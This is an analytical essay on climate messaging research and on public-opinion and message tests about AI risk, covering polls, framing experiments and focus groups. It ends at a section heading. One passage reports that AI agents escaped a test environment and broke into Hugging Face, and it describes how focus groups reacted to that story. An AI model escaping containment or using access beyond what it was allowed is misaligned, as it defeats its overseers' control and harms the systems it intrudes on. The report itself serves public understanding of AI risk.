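The best evidence for framing from outside surveys comes from an advertising campaign. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale aimed the online video series *New Climate Voices* at conservatives in two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. An advertising company picked people "in the middle of the spectrum on climate change beliefs" and showed them the videos as often as possible for a month, according to Grist.

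The researchers compared 1,600 surveys from before and after the campaign. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* reports that the share of Republicans who understood that warming is happening and mainly caused by humans rose by several percentage points. More of them also considered it personally important and expected it to harm future generations. The result is more impressive than the same gain among people shown the advertisements in a survey, because these people saw them in their ordinary browsing, alongside everything else on the internet.

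The online advertising experiment is stronger evidence for repetition and good messengers than for new frames. Its speakers included evangelicals and retired military officers, and they mostly presented facts about climate science, according to The Journalist's Resource's *After an experimental online advertising campaign, Republicans shifted their views*. The article also quotes the researchers' caution that changing basic beliefs does not always change behaviour or support for policy. The results don't show how many of the people persuaded still held their new beliefs a year later.

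Defenders of framing can also argue that a one-off experiment tests the wrong thing, since Nisbet's original proposal was to repeat the new frames through trusted media and opinion leaders. If voters hear from their doctor, their pastor and their local paper over several years that coal smoke harms children, the effect could be much larger than that of one paragraph from a stranger. Small effects can also be worthwhile when messages are cheap to send. Rode and colleagues calculate that with an effect of 0.08, a campaign must reach about 31 people to gain one extra believer if half of the audience already believes. At that rate, an online video with a million views would gain more than 30,000 believers.

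This reply applies even to the null results. If participants in 2016 had already heard for years that clean energy creates jobs, the argument might have persuaded everyone it was going to persuade before the experiment began. The experiment would then have measured only the effect of hearing it once more.

All of this is plausible, but Rode and colleagues point out that the evidence doesn't settle whether the effects of repeated messages accumulate. People may tire of the messages or drift back to their earlier views before the next one, and opponents can repeat their own messages too.

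There is better evidence that political leaders can move opinion by much more than 3 points. Robert Brulle and colleagues found in 2012 that Americans' concern about climate change between 2002 and 2010 followed the economy and what politicians said and did much more closely than it followed the weather. That is a correlation, and politicians also follow the public. But conservative support for the Green New Deal collapsed within four months, as Republicans heard about it from their own side, and that drop was far larger than any effect in the megastudy.

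This supports the argument that communication matters, though it doesn't help campaigners much, since they can recruit a retired admiral but not a party's leaders. Where leaders have spoken most, they have often argued against the campaigners' position.

Voelkel's team plans to test its best messages in field experiments. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, told Reinhart and Pobis that he was open to finding that psychological techniques don't help, in which case people should put their effort elsewhere.

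## Does it help to talk about energy bills and leave climate change unsaid?

Talking about energy bills probably helps Democratic candidates, because nearly all American voters worry about prices. There is very little evidence that leaving out climate change helps them further. In the most direct experiment so far, candidates who made climate a top priority won slightly more support overall but lost some among committed Republicans. Avoiding the subject may also make climate laws harder to pass later, but that claim still rests mostly on argument, and Democrats have done so for only about two years.

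These studies mostly test which messages win votes for Democrats, while the framing experiments tested which ones win support for climate policy. The results can differ, because a message about energy bills may help a candidate without committing anyone to cutting emissions.

### How the original reason dropped out

Campaigners who talked about health, jobs or security were adding a reason to act on climate change. After Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election, many Democrats concluded that the party had talked too much about the planet and too little about the cost of living. They started talking about electricity prices and stopped mentioning the climate. Critics use the term "climate hushing" for politicians and campaigners deliberately avoiding the subject. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, who has given more than 300 speeches on climate change, attacks those who recommend this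 approach as "climate hushers".

The centrist think tank Third Way gave this advice while Joe Biden was still running. Its *Beyond the Climate Voter* said that clean energy could win votes if Democrats talked about its economic gains and not its climate benefits. In Common Dreams (2026), the climate campaigner Bill McKibben recalls that activists were happy to keep quiet during Harris's campaign because Biden had already given them the Inflation Reduction Act and they wanted her elected to protect it.

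Two documents by House Democrats show the change. In 2020 the House Select Committee on the Climate Crisis published the report "Solving the Climate Crisis". In September 2026 nine members of the Sustainable Energy and Environment Coalition published the Thriving Economy Project. It covers many of the same subjects, such as energy, farming and disaster recovery, and repeats some of the report's proposals. But the members don't call it climate policy, according to Heatmap's *Even Democrats Don’t Talk About ‘Climate Change’ Anymore* (2026). They justify cleaner energy on the grounds of affordability, economic opportunity, resilience and competitiveness.

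The words "climate change" remain mainly in passages about preparing for disasters and adapting infrastructure to higher seas and hotter days. The document therefore cites climate change as a reason to cope with warming, as the Pentagon did, but gives other reasons for the measures that would slow it. The policies may be at least as broad as they were in 2020.

### The case for leaving climate out

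In September 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-aligned think tank, advised, "Don't say climate change." Its own poll found that voters in battleground states considered climate change a problem but cared more about affordability and health care, as WhoWhatWhy reported. They also strongly associated the words "climate" and "climate change" with the Democrats. Tré Easton, a Searchlight vice president, has since said that candidates can discuss climate as part of energy policy.

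Third Way reached a similar conclusion from a survey of 1,000 likely voters that it ran with the polling firm Impact Research. *Poll Shows Americans Want Affordable, All-of-the-Above Energy* (Becker, 2025) reports that 83% said their energy costs had risen in the last few years. Only 2% of all respondents, and only 3% of Democrats, named climate change among their top priorities for elected officials.

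The environment looks less marginal in another question from the same survey. When asked what should matter most in making electricity, 31% of respondents chose reducing pollution and carbon emissions. Affordability, reliability and energy independence averaged 23% each, though Third Way stresses that 69% chose one of these instead.

Heatmap commissioned a larger study from Embold Research, a polling firm. *Communicating about Climate and Clean Energy in an Age of Affordability* (Everett, 2026) describes a survey of 3,210 registered voters in late 2025, 15 long interviews the following winter, and a second survey of 2,161 voters in June 2026. Embold merged the Six Americas into "Persuadeds" (the Alarmed), "Skeptics" (the Doubtful and Dismissive), and "Persuadables" (everyone in between).

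Climate change ranked last among the eleven issues in the first survey, with 53% calling it very or extremely important. At least nine in ten said the same of the economy and of inflation. For "the environment" the figure was 70%, and the gap between the two terms came entirely from the Persuadables and Skeptics. All three groups rated lower energy costs over time among the most attractive results of climate action. Greater energy independence was the only result that a majority of every group considered a major benefit.

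These polls are good evidence for starting with energy prices. They are weaker evidence for not mentioning climate change, because a low ranking doesn't show that voters dislike hearing about an issue.

### Do voters believe that clean energy is cheap?

The affordability message, that wind and solar power will lower people's bills, has a factual basis. *Costs take center stage at New York's Climate Week* (Harder, 2026) cites a 2026 analysis by the financial firm Lazard, according to which wind and solar remain the cheapest new sources of power in the United States without subsidies. But their variable output adds other costs to the grid.

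Voters are not so sure that clean energy lowers bills. In Third Way's poll, 41% thought that doubling wind and solar power would lower electricity costs and 35% thought it would raise them. While 57% expected clean energy to cut costs in the long run, only 37% expected savings soon. Just 6% had recently heard that clean energy could reduce bills, and 11% had heard that it was expensive or had other economic drawbacks.

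Groups that campaign for clean energy report better results. Climate Power's *Utility Bills, Clean Energy, & Electoral Opportunity in 2026* (2026), based on research the group commissioned with the League of Conservation Voters, says voters see clean energy as one of the few sectors helping to lower costs. The Potential Energy Coalition, which designs and tests climate messages, found that people in several countries chose clean energy over fossil fuels, by four to one, as the better path to affordability. CleanTechnica (2026) argued that this margin was almost certainly due largely to Europeans, who had lived through the energy shock after Russia invaded Ukraine.

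Heatmap's *Why ‘Clean Is Cheap, Cheap Is Clean’ Isn’t Breaking Through* (2026) reported from its Embold polling that the argument that clean energy is cheap was falling short. Heatmap has no obvious reason to want that argument to fail.

The savings are small at first, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose a household pays $150 a month for electricity, half for generating the power and half for wires and other costs. If new solar farms supply a tenth of the power at 20% less than the old source, the household saves $150 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or $1.50 a month. The US government expected residential electricity prices to rise by about 5% in 2026, which would add $7.50. The household would see a higher bill and have little reason to think the solar farms had saved it money.

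Opponents haven't won this argument either. Climate Advocacy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which reading that renewable energy is "not reliable" did not change people's beliefs about whether renewables could lower their bills. But many swing voters had hardly followed the debate, so their views could still change.

In its May 2026 guide, *A broader audience & greater impact*, the Potential Energy Coalition advises campaigners to name climate change and describe it as a cost people already feel through destructive weather, insurance premiums and energy bills. The coalition claims that better messages can raise support by double digits, which would be several times the usual gain in the megastudy of famous climate messages.

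Drastic language is probably not a good alternative to leaving climate change unsaid. Heatmap's *Why Saying ‘Climate Crisis’ Falls Flat* (2026) describes a study suggesting that sceptical voters don't respond to such language and concerned voters find it depressing.

### The case for mentioning climate

In the summer of 2026, the 2035 Initiative, a climate policy centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested whether talking about climate change costs candidates votes. It asked about 3,500 people to choose between pairs of invented candidates, and randomly varied whether each candidate treated each of six issues as a top priority, a priority or not a priority.

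*‘Climate hushing’ has swept the Democratic Party*, a Grist article republished by KEYT, reports that making climate change a top priority raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 4.5 percentage points. Doing so made no difference among people open to voting Republican and hurt candidates among committed Republicans, who were unlikely to vote for a Democrat anyway.

Searchlight replied in *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one* (Deiseroth, 2026) that affordability and health care helped candidates three to four times as much as climate did, which would be about 14 to 18 points. It added that a real candidate has only a thirty-second advertisement or a short clip to make an impression, and can't have several top priorities.

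Suppose a candidate runs ten advertisements, and each issue's effect is proportional to its share of them. If running all ten on affordability would gain 15 points, switching one from prices to climate loses 1.5 points and gains 0.45, for a net loss of 1.05. The switch makes more sense if voters have already heard so much about prices that a tenth advertisement would tell them nothing new.

Deiseroth therefore makes a convincing case for what to put first, but doesn't show that briefly mentioning climate does harm. By Deiseroth's own account, the 2035 Initiative recommends leading with affordability while keeping climate on the agenda, an approach that gained 2.7 points. Easton replies in the Grist article that a campaign should look for the biggest benefit it can get and not bother with small ones.

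The two sides also disagree about what "climate" should mean in a poll. Deiseroth objects that the experiment tested "action on climate change" in general, when climate campaigners also want unpopular policies such as a ban on new petrol cars. The New Republic's *Here’s the Data Showing Why Dems Must Keep Talking About Climate* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that centrist groups rely on polling about policies that are always unpopular. Both complaints are fair, because a candidate who mentions climate change will have to answer questions about particular policies but needn't support every one that activists propose.

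Other evidence suggests that climate change gives Democrats a small advantage. *Conventional wisdom says climate change is a losing issue for Trump opponents* (Yoder, 2026), also in Grist, cites a study co-written by the economist Matt Burgess. It estimated that without climate change as an issue, Republicans could have gained about 3% in the 2020 popular vote, enough to win. That estimate depends on modelling a hypothetical election. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, surveyed 5,000 voters around the 2024 election. By a 21-point margin, swing voters saw efforts to fight climate change as a reason to prefer Harris over Donald Trump, but they preferred Trump on inflation and immigration, which mattered more to them.

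The Environmental Voter Project, which tries to get environmentalists to vote, commissioned a survey of 5,014 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races. In its *Midterm Battleground State Poll* (2026), 59% wanted politicians to talk more about "climate change and pollution" and 17% wanted them to talk less. In a national survey by Yale researchers in autumn 2025, 41% wanted candidates to talk more about efforts to reduce global warming. The samples differ, but adding "pollution" probably explains some of the gap, because "the environment" did much better than "climate change" in the Embold survey.

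A little evidence comes from outside the United States. Clean Energy Canada (2025), a think tank that favours the energy transition, tested party platforms from British Columbia's 2024 election. It found no group of voters attracted by playing down climate change, and supporters of every party preferred platforms that treated it as a serious threat.

Whitehouse argues that campaigners can talk about both climate and prices, because warming raises insurance premiums, grocery bills and health costs. In a 2026 poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago, which Harder cites, a third of Americans said extreme weather had increased their home insurance premiums or deductibles. This version of the affordability message presents climate change as the cause of higher costs, so it also gives people a reason to cut emissions.

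### Does silence avoid the party label?

People who favor leaving climate change unsaid think the term acts as a partisan cue that could put a Republican off even a cheap solar farm. This is plausible given the fate of the Green New Deal and Embold's finding that people outside the most concerned group care much more about "the environment" than about "climate change".

But the 2035 Initiative tested the word "climate" directly and found no such effect on support for policy. It asked about a government programme to invest in solar and wind energy, and varied whether the stated goal was addressing climate change, developing new energy sources or reducing pollution. About two-thirds of respondents, and about 60% of Republicans, supported the programme whichever goal was stated. People may give climate change a low rating as an issue and still support investment in solar and wind.

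Searchlight's finding that voters already associate climate change with Democrats also weakens its advice. If voters know where the party stands, a candidate who doesn't mention climate change may not hide much, and Republicans can still bring it up.

The campaigns that supporters of silence admire don't settle whether it works. Liam Kerr of WelcomePAC, a centre-left political action committee, pointed Grist to Jared Golden, a Democrat who won a Maine district that Trump carried by almost 10 points. Golden had advertised his votes to increase oil and gas production. He was openly disagreeing with climate campaigners, so his win is little evidence about silence. Both sides cite Zohran Mamdani's successful campaign for mayor of New York, in which he barely mentioned climate change, as support for their view. Easton considers him a climate hawk who kept quiet, while Ramamurthy and Vijay, in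 *Affordability and Climate Action Don't Have to be Opposites*, argue that free buses and similar promises were climate policy presented in terms of affordability.

Leaving climate change unsaid could still help in lawmaking if it keeps a measure from becoming one party's project. Easton argues that such projects rarely last. Congress quietly renewed the clean-energy tax credits for decades, which fits this argument.

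### When gas is cheaper

The American Prospect (2026) summarizes the geographer Matt Huber's argument that renewable energy has improved so much that politicians can now cut emissions substantially without mentioning climate change. This approach works as long as clean energy is also cheaper.

Suppose a power company can get electricity from a new wind farm at $50 a megawatt-hour or from a gas plant at $60. Someone who wants low bills and someone who worries about warming will both choose wind. If gas prices then fall and the plant's power drops to $45, the person who cares only about bills should switch to gas. The gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the extra $5 for wind works out to about $12.50 for each tonne avoided. That is a low price, but a campaign that has talked only about bills has given voters no reason to pay it.

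The problem is larger for products such as steel and aviation fuel, where the clean version usually costs more. Americans have also become less willing to pay. In 2026, the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute found that they would pay an average of about $29 a month, the lowest inflation-adjusted figure in the ten years it has asked. Nobody has shown that affordability messages caused the fall, and high petrol prices are an obvious alternative explanation.

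Third Way's poll shows how the affordability message can lead to narrower policy. The message that worked best with independents called for investment in "every energy source" that could meet growing demand, including wind and solar. A politician could act on that message by building gas plants. In the same poll, 59% preferred a mix of clean energy and fossil fuels for electricity.

### Less talk, but not yet less worry

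Matto Mildenberger, who worked on the 2035 Initiative's surveys, expects silence to make climate change less salient and leave Democrats unprepared to act when they next have power. He credits the loud debate before the 2020 election with making the Inflation Reduction Act possible. Whitehouse calls this a "leadership lack loop", in which leaders stop talking about an issue, voters lose enthusiasm, and leaders take this as a reason to say even less. This view has some support from Brulle's earlier finding that public concern followed what politicians said and did.

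News coverage of climate change has fallen. McKibben cites counts showing about 32% less online coverage in 2025 than in 2024, and 35% less on the main broadcast networks. Opponents noticed the quiet too. *Climate Deniers Expected More Resistance to Trump’s Fossil Fuel Blitz* (Takver, 2026) reports that Marc Morano, a long-time climate denier, said he had "never seen anything like this".

But the public hasn't become less worried. In Gallup's spring 2026 poll, 44% of Americans worried a great deal about global warming, close to the record of 46% in 2020. Climate change ranked 24th of 25 voting issues in a 2025 Yale survey, but Yoder attributes that mainly to other concerns, such as protecting democracy, becoming more urgent. So the first part of the loop has happened, but polls about worry don't yet show the second. The second part might take longer, or heatwaves and fires may be keeping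 people worried regardless of what politicians say.

### The November 2026 midterms

The midterm elections were a poor test, because so few candidates campaigned on climate change. Shortly before the vote, Lavelle (2026) reported in *Climate Is on the Ballot* that climate policy was at stake but was missing from candidates' messages. Democrats won Congress. Duncan Meisel, who campaigns against advertising agencies that work for fossil fuel companies, then told businesses in *The Era of Climate Hushing is Coming to an End. What's Next?* (2026) that the elections had proved climate hushing wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that most of the winners had not campaigned on climate change.

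The result is also weak evidence that leaving climate change unsaid helped Democrats. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and by September petrol cost 37% more than a year earlier because of the war with Iran. To test whether silence helped, researchers would need to compare similar districts where Democrats talked about climate change with ones where they didn't.

The elections are better evidence of what happens afterwards. On 1 December, *The New York Times* reported that Democrats were looking for ways to advance climate measures without calling them that, partly because they lacked "a clear mandate from voters". Ball (2026) points out in *Clean Versus Climate?* that they had hardly asked voters for one. Ball argues that polls supply the mandate anyway, citing a Gallup survey in which 52% of registered Democrats called climate change extremely important to their vote.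 But a survey of Democrats probably won't reassure a member of Congress from a district that Trump won.

Jeff Navin, a clean-energy lobbyist whom the *Times* quoted, favours small changes in every bill that moves forward. Ball would accept those but also wants Congress to pass stronger bills now, so they are ready for a new president in 2029. Trump can veto either kind until then. States with Democratic governors can try both approaches sooner.

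## What do message tests on AI risk show so far?

Most Americans already say they want AI regulated, including with rules to keep it under human control, and the two parties differ little on this. But they rank AI well below prices and health care as an issue. So campaigners worried about catastrophe mostly need messages that make people care more and act, and researchers have tested very few messages for those effects.

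When people compare messages side by side, they usually favor warnings about jobs and children over warnings about extinction. In randomized experiments, however, headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, and did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. No experiment appears to have compared how much extinction, jobs, child-safety and security messages each raise support for the same law.

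### Where does AI rank among public concerns?

Shortly before the November 2026 midterms, American voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran, according to Gallup polling reported in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). Respondents to a survey by the polling centre AP-NORC put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

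Europeans also ranked AI low as a concern. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

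People can rank AI low and still be uneasy about it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes another AP-NORC poll, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Few thought one party would handle it better than the other.

Which harm people rank first depends heavily on how the question is asked. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. But respondents could rate every goal as important. When a Politico poll made people choose their biggest concern, 29% picked higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans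 See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

Job losses are the harm people most widely expect. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that six in ten people in Britain think AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, and half expect something worse than a normal recession.

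Many people also agree with warnings about extinction when pollsters present them. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites that figure alongside a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, in which only about 40% agreed. Respondents could agree without giving anything up, and neither survey asked them to rank extinction against anything else.

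### The Seismic Foundation's message test

Trippenbach and colleagues' paper is the usual source for the claim that talk of extinction puts the public off. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans, using 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely. Each respondent saw each message about three times on average.

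Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least between wordings. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract ranks it last "across all demographics", but in the results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which loosely resembles what campaigners hoped for when they framed climate change as a security issue.

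This test, like the five-country survey on climate and health, could only rank the messages against each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them made people more eager to act.

With only three messages per theme, a single message can also determine how the theme scores. One mental-health message, about a chatbot therapist that left its user doubting what was real, did very badly. Without it, mental health would have scored about average. Similarly, three sentences on extinction are weak evidence about warnings of catastrophe in general.

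The researchers' focus groups raise a doubt about the winning theme too. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message can therefore be the most compelling of the four without leading anyone to call their representative.

A poll by another campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, seems to contradict the ranking. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, people rated "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons not to develop advanced AI. Both results can be true, because the reasons people rate highly need not be the ones that get them to sign a petition. Each result also suits the strategy of the organization that published it, so some caution about both is sensible.

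### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics also often complain that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in the peer-reviewed paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British.

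Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about either catastrophe from AI, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

On a five-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the standard deviation was about 1.1, which is typical for such scales, the standardized effect was roughly 0.25. That is about three times the average for climate messages on belief or concern. (On a ten-point scale, the effect was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for running many tests.)

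The evidence on distraction is mixed but mostly reassuring. In the first experiment, the same headlines slightly raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause present harms. In the second, they lowered the rating of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, a drop that was not quite statistically significant after correction. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. A small effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

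Participants thought catastrophe was less likely than present harms, but they rated the two about equally significant if they did happen. The scale may not have let them express how much worse extinction would be than a biased hiring tool, or they may not have taken the catastrophic statements literally. Either way, telling people that the stakes are enormous may not be enough if they don't find the event believable.

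These experiments provide much less evidence about politics. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people about AI policies and invited them to support a petition, but their main article reports only the ratings of AI's risks and benefits.

### A politician's speech about jobs

The most informative experiment on jobs did include questions about policy. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement about automation and AI by an invented politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two, and a control group read no statement.

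In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The 6.7-point gain is well above the 1 to 4 points typical of the famous climate messages, perhaps partly because AI was a newer subject.

Support for particular policies depended less on which statement people were given. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, and probably for regulation and education too, so some of the effect may come from simply bringing up the subject. But people given the pessimistic statement were more supportive of taxing companies that use robots than people given the optimistic one.

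Other experiments on jobs suggest something similar. In one cited by Battiston and colleagues, workers watched a video of an AI system doing the task they did most often. The video affected their support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites another in which a message about AI replacing workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

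Getting people to act was harder. Battiston and colleagues offered participants three petitions on Change.org. About 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. The pessimistic statement, which had raised demand for intervention the most, had no significant effect on willingness to sign, and the other two reduced it by about 3 points. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the study doesn't show whether the pessimistic one led more people to sign.

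The effects on policy views were also no longer detectable when the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later. Donald Trump had won the US election and Germany's government had collapsed in the meantime, which may have made participants forget the paragraph they had read about robots. If the participants were split evenly, each group had about 750 people, and a difference between two groups would need to be about 5 points to be distinguishable from chance. The follow-up would probably have detected the 6.7-point effect if all of it had lasted, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size.

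### The Hugging Face incident in focus groups

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages at the time, using focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who turned a dial up or down as they listened (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

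The script moved from current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, to catastrophic risk and then to regulation. In the first round, Engagious supported the warning about catastrophe by noting that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, shared the worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced the three executives with the story of the break-in, which most participants had not heard about. It reports that the warning, which had sounded like scaremongering, now seemed plausible, and that many participants were horrified.

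This fits what Hoes and Gilardi found about believability, but the comparison between rounds is poorly controlled. The second script also included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. There was no control group, and a few dozen people talking in a room can influence one another.

Perhaps more important for campaigners, participants in the firm's first round supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The rules included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch". Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific measures.

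### Which rules do people want?

People's views become clearer when they have to choose between policies. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, left control to government or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

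Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to 56%. Government control and international rules each added only about 3 points. The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three settings and did not vary with left-right ideology. It was among the strongest in the United States, weaker in India, and just short of statistical significance in China.

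The other preferences varied more by country. Americans favoured government control over self-regulation by companies, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference between the two. These results offer little support for the hope that the public in the two leading AI countries will demand a treaty.

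Participants overall had no clear preference between government and company control of AI in the workplace. A campaign about jobs could therefore persuade people to support "safety" and still leave them content to let employers write the rules. The experiment didn't cover extinction or loss of control in general, though the part on warfare came closest.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the American polling and advocacy group AI Policy Institute, reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters that asked directly about the most powerful AI systems. Most questions set a policy against an alternative. The mandatory standards described in the survey included safeguards against AI escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

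| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| A local data centre with AI rules or no data centre | 47% | 38% |
| A local data centre without AI rules or no data centre | 21% | 57% |

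Support for keeping data centres out fell by 19 points when the alternative was to allow them with rules, so it is risky to quote a single number for public opposition to data centres, or to a pause in AI development. The rules also included worker retraining, and part of their appeal may have come from that combination.

Support was even higher when the survey asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. For example, 84% agreed that Congress should deal with the risk of losing control of AI, including 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans. People tend to agree with statements in polls, so the forced-choice questions are a better guide. Even on those questions, support was already so high that a message could raise it only a little.

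Republicans were somewhat more supportive of security measures than Democrats. National-security testing of AI had the support of 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats, and controls on exports to adversaries had the support of 72% and 61%. With only about 340 Republicans in the sample, these gaps are barely large enough to take seriously. Among the survey's eight questions about federal oversight, the one on national-security testing had the lowest overall support, at 59%, but the questions described different policies, so this doesn't show that security is a weak frame.

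### What researchers have not tested

None of these studies showed people a warning about AI catastrophe followed by an opponent's reply. The most likely reply is that regulation would let China win. When a Fox News poll included that argument in a question, eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred racing ahead of countries like China. That is encouraging for campaigners, but a clause in a poll is much weaker than months of advertising. Engagious tested an optimistic script and found it unconvincing, but the script's claims about miraculous gains in health and food production were easy to doubt. Engagious also found that some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself.

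The balanced statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment is the closest thing to a rival frame in the tests so far. Its effect on demand for intervention was about 60% as large as the pessimistic statement's. But it came from a single politician who promised something to everybody, so the result may not hold against real opponents who are trying to win.

The two-month follow-up concerned jobs, and none of these studies checked whether a warning about catastrophe still affected people weeks later. They also didn't show that a message about AI led people to give up money, time or a vote for their usual party. Wilson reports that 56% of people in a pilot study said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, but that is easy to say just after reading it.

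The largest open question is whether concern about a familiar harm carries over to catastrophic risk. Bullock and colleagues found in American data from 2023, and Lundgren and Tallberg found across their seven countries, that people who see AI as riskier want stricter rules. But these are correlations, and neither shows that people alarmed by a campaign about jobs will then support rules against losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, who favour starting with familiar harms, accept that concern doesn't carry over automatically and that such campaigns could get no further than measures like age limits for chatbots.

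Researchers could begin to answer this with data published by Hoes and Gilardi, who asked people who had read only about present harms to rate catastrophic risks as well. For a proper test, researchers would randomly assign people to read about extinction, jobs, children, national security or nothing. They would then ask everyone about a rule that matters mainly for catastrophic risks, such as a guaranteed way to shut down the most powerful systems, and ask again a month later. If about 65% supported the rule to begin with, the researchers would need roughly 4,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain. The total of 20,000 is fewer than took part in the second climate megastudy.

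## Where does the climate precedent fit AI risk, and where does it not?

Arguments about jobs, security and health work differently for AI than they did for climate change. Climate campaigners promised new jobs, while campaigners on AI risk warn that people will lose the jobs they have. Defence officials never wanted a warmer planet, but many want powerful AI before China has it. And better health is among the main benefits Americans hope AI will bring.

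The climate precedent fits AI risk most closely as a warning that these framings can narrow policy. Cutting carbon dioxide reduces nearly every harm from warming at once, but many remedies for AI's familiar harms would leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged. AI campaigners may have far less time than climate campaigners, but they have some advantages. The two US parties are much closer on AI than on climate, and only a few companies build the most powerful systems.

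### From jobs gained to jobs lost

Green jobs could build support only if people noticed a new factory and credited a federal law for it, and few did. A warning about AI and work depends on people noticing a loss and blaming the technology, which is probably easier. Anton Leicht, who studies AI politics at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, points out in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that companies already blame AI for layoffs it did not cause, because it makes a convenient story. He thinks unemployed graduates would get particular sympathy, since so many families have children hoping for an office career.

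This puts AI campaigners in roughly the position the coal industry held in the climate debate, defending jobs people already have. Workers who fear for their jobs have a reason to support regulation, while the AI industry has to promise jobs that don't exist yet. Josh Vlasto, who speaks for an AI-industry super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money on elections), told Semafor that AI had "unbelievable opportunities to create jobs" and improve health care (*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

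Warnings of job losses can also backfire. If campaigners predict mass unemployment and it doesn't come for several years, opponents will quote the prediction back at them.

It can also lead to measures that have little to do with how companies develop AI. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator, put lost jobs "at the top of the list" of AI's risks and joined Mark Warner, a moderate Democrat, on a bill to track them, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Tracking job losses is sensible and has attracted both parties, but it doesn't limit AI itself.

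### A hazard to prepare for or a race to win?

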